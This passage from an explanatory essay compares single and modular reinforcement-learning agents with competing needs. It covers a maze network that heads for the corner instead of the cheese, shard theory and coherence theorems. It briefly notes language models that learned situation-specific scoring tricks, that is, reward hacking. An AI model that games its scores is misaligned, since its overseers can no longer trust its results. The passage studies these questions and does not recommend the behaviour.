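Combining learners is partly a voting problem. Simpkins and Isbell cite a proof, adapted from Arrow's theorem about elections, that no rule for combining learners can meet five reasonable conditions at once when there are three or more actions. Two of the conditions are that rescaling a learner's values should not change the outcome and that no learner should always get its way.

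Their solution is an arbitrator that learns which learner to follow in each situation from a single, separate reward for the rabbit's overall success. It follows the wolf-avoider when the wolf is close and the food-finder otherwise. This rabbit did about as well as one that added values on matched scales, and rescaling did not hurt its performance. However, it always takes the chosen learner's top-valued action, so in the table above it would go left or right but never take the compromise of going straight ahead.

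### Four needs in a grid world

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, compared the two designs on needs similar to hunger and thirst. Their agent moved around a grid with four resources, each most plentiful around a different point. It had an internal level for each resource, starting at 0.5 with a target of 5. At every step, each level rose by the amount of that resource on the agent's new square and fell by a small constant. An agent that stayed near one resource would therefore run short of the others.

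For the agent with one learner, the researchers combined the four needs into a single drive,

D = √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴)

where each d is the distance between a level and its target. The reward at each step was the fall in D. In the modular agent, each of four Q-learners received the fall in d² for its own need, and the agent added their values. Both agents had about 1.09 million weights in total, and both used a γ of 0.5, which suited the single learner best.

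The single learner did better the longer it spent taking random actions at the start. The modular agent needed almost no random actions to do at least as well as the best single learners. Halfway through training, the researchers fixed one level at 20, far outside the range either agent had encountered. The single learner's control of the other three levels deteriorated and did not clearly recover, while the modular agent kept them steady.

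The team's fuller study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), found the same advantages in various environments. The modular agents also coped well as the number of needs grew. One of the researchers' two explanations is that conflict between needs makes the agent explore. When one learner's values prevail, the agent goes somewhere the other learners would not have chosen, and they learn from the visit.

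The other explanation is that separate learners represent the problem more efficiently. The rabbit's world has 25 squares, so the rabbit, the wolf and the food can be arranged in 15,625 ways. A learner that considers only the rabbit and the wolf faces only 625 arrangements. Another moving object would multiply the 15,625 arrangements by 25 for a single learner, but would add only 625 if a separate learner handled it. Dulberg and colleagues gave every learner the full view, so each had to learn what it could ignore.

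A small experiment by Laroche and colleagues supports the second explanation. They trained networks to predict values in a fruit-collecting task from 1,000 examples. With perfect predictions, values for the combined reward lead to better play than the sum of separate Q-values. But the separate values were much easier for the networks to learn, so the sum led to better play when the trained networks' predictions were used.

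However, the comparison by Dulberg and colleagues changes the reward as well as the number of learners, because the four separate rewards do not add up to the combined one. Suppose one level is 4 below its target and the others are on target. Raising it by 1 earns 7 in either design. If another level is stuck at 20, which is 15 above its target, the same improvement earns the separate learner 7 but the single learner only 0.39, because the large fixed term dominates the square root in its reward. The single learner may therefore have lost control partly because it earned almost nothing for such improvements. A fairer test would give the single learner the sum of the four separate rewards.

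Related work does not settle this question. *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* (2024) found that undivided agents generalised worse than modular ones, even when the undivided agents had ten times as much training, but its modules had different functions rather than different needs. *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants* (2025) describes an agent that also arbitrates among several value functions, but to handle changing tasks rather than competing needs.

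### Cheese or corner

All these agents had several rewards or several learners by design, but a network trained on one reward can also end up with what look like two goals. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network of 3.5 million weights that another team had trained to reach a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always within the 5 × 5 squares in the top-right corner, so heading for the corner worked nearly as well as heading for the cheese.

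The researchers then allowed the cheese to be anywhere in the maze, and analysed about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner separated at some point. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. In others it passed the cheese and headed for the corner, and in a few it reached neither.

Always guessing "cheese" would therefore predict the outcome 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model was right 82.4% of the time using three distances: the straight line from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and the straight line from the fork to the cheese. The network was less likely to go for the cheese as each distance increased. The distance between the cheese and the corner mattered most, as accuracy fell to 75.9% without it but stayed above 81% when either of the others was removed.

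Two other networks were trained with the cheese always in the corner square or always within a 2 × 2 block at the corner, and neither went after cheese that was far from the corner. Apparently, a network learned to follow the cheese only if training had separated the cheese from the corner to some extent.

The researchers also found that 11 of the 128 channels (grids of numbers that correspond to positions in the maze) halfway through the network tracked the location of the cheese. Raising a single number in one channel, out of 32,768 numbers in that layer, often made the network head for the matching place in the maze. Other edits weakened the pull of the cheese and strengthened the pull of the corner, separately or together, which suggests that the two goals rely on partly separate machinery. However, edits meant to strengthen the pull of the cheese or weaken the pull of the corner had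 little effect.

### Whether several values merge into one

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals that depend on context. This fits shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner put forward in 2022. Turner also supervised the maze study. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, a research centre where Turner worked, describes human values as influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts. Rewards create these influences, or shards. For example, if a friend's smile is rewarding, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend, and a friendship shard forms. An interview with Pope on the podcast AXRP (2023) describes the theory as emphasising what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime.

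Others expect planning and reflection to merge such values into a single ranking. A planning agent has to compare whole courses of action, many of which serve several values at once, and a common measure makes this possible. Those who hold this view also rely on coherence theorems. As *Why Subagents?* summarises them, an agent either acts as if maximising one utility function, which scores every outcome, or it wastes resources or can be exploited. Training that rewards results should therefore tend to remove inconsistencies.

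Another objection comes from human psychology. In *Shard Theory*, a forum post about whether the theory is true of people, ErisApprentice (2024) accepts that the theory resembles some kinds of learning, such as conditioning, but argues that it neglects top-down influences, which may make values less tied to the contexts in which people learned them. For instance, someone who resolves to be honest can be honest even in a situation where honesty has never brought a reward.

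According to the Alignment Forum's *Shard Theory* entry, the shards of a large network could be sophisticated enough to negotiate with one another, which might explain why people change their values after moral reflection. Negotiation would not necessarily produce a single ranking, though it could if the shards agreed on a fixed exchange rate between the things they value.

Suppose an agent has a food shard and a water shard, and accepts a trade only if neither loses. Holding 1 unit of food and 3 of water, it refuses to swap for 3 of food and 1 of water, and it would also refuse to swap back. Indifference between the two bundles can't explain this, because the agent also refuses to trade the first bundle for 4 of food and 1 of water, which an indifferent agent should accept. Its preferences are therefore incomplete. *Why Subagents?* identifies incompleteness as a point on which coherence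 theorems differ. This agent can't be exploited even though it has no single ranking, because no sequence of trades can leave it with less of either good.

Greater intelligence might not produce a merger either. According to the post *Selection processes for subagents*, the parts of a human brain might not unite to pursue what the person would want on reflection, even if they were smarter and communicated more.

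The maze network cannot show what reflection would do. Yudelson and Ivanov's more recent language models are closer to what shard theory would predict, because their scoring tricks were mostly tied to particular situations. However, the models learned from a narrow range of tasks.

### When switching counts as incoherence

As with the mice at the two spouts, switching alone is poor evidence against a single aim. The single learner of Dulberg and colleagues had to move between resources to keep its one drive function, D, low. If its food level is 4 below target, its water level is 3 below, and its other two levels are on target, one unit of food lowers D by 5.6 and one unit of water by 1.9, so it should eat. After two units of food, the shortfalls are 2 and 3, so it should drink. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) also derives an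 agent's reward from its bodily state.

A sharper test is whether choices depend on something irrelevant to the supposed aim. We have to decide in advance what counts as relevant, because almost any behaviour maximises some function if the function can include every detail of the situation. In the maze, a single aim in which both the cheese and the corner had value could explain why the network ignored cheese many steps away. It could not so easily explain why straight-line distance mattered even when the number of steps was the same. Cheese just behind a wall is close in a straight line but may take dozens of steps to reach. Under such an aim, the distance from the fork to the corner should also matter, but that distance alone predicted the network's choice no better than always guessing "cheese".

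The researchers are less sure that straight-line distance affects the network's choice than that path length does. Across 13 networks trained with different cheese locations, a longer path to the cheese always made the network less likely to go for it. A longer straight-line distance did so in nine networks, made no difference in three and had the opposite effect in one. A network might also use straight-line distance as a rough estimate of path length. Its effect would then be evidence of a mistake about how to reach the goal rather than of a second goal. The same doubt applies to language models that respond to accidental features of a prompt.

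Exploitable cycles are stronger evidence. Suppose an agent in the kitchen will trade a bottle of water and a coin for a sandwich, and in the garden will trade a sandwich and a coin for the water. If someone moves it back and forth without letting it eat or drink, it loses two coins every round trip and ends up with the same bottle of water. No single ranking can explain both trades, unless the rooms themselves affect how useful food and water are. If the agent drank between trades, its needs would change and the trades could be sensible. The tester therefore has to return the agent to the same state and repeat the trades often enough to rule out random errors.

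An agent can also be incoherent without cycling. The waiting agent of Laroche and colleagues gets neither of two rewards when it could have had either, although each of its learners has a consistent aim. If the learners instead evaluate the policy the agent actually follows, the same pair produces an agent that maximises a single total reward. The presence of separate learners therefore does not determine whether an agent behaves coherently.
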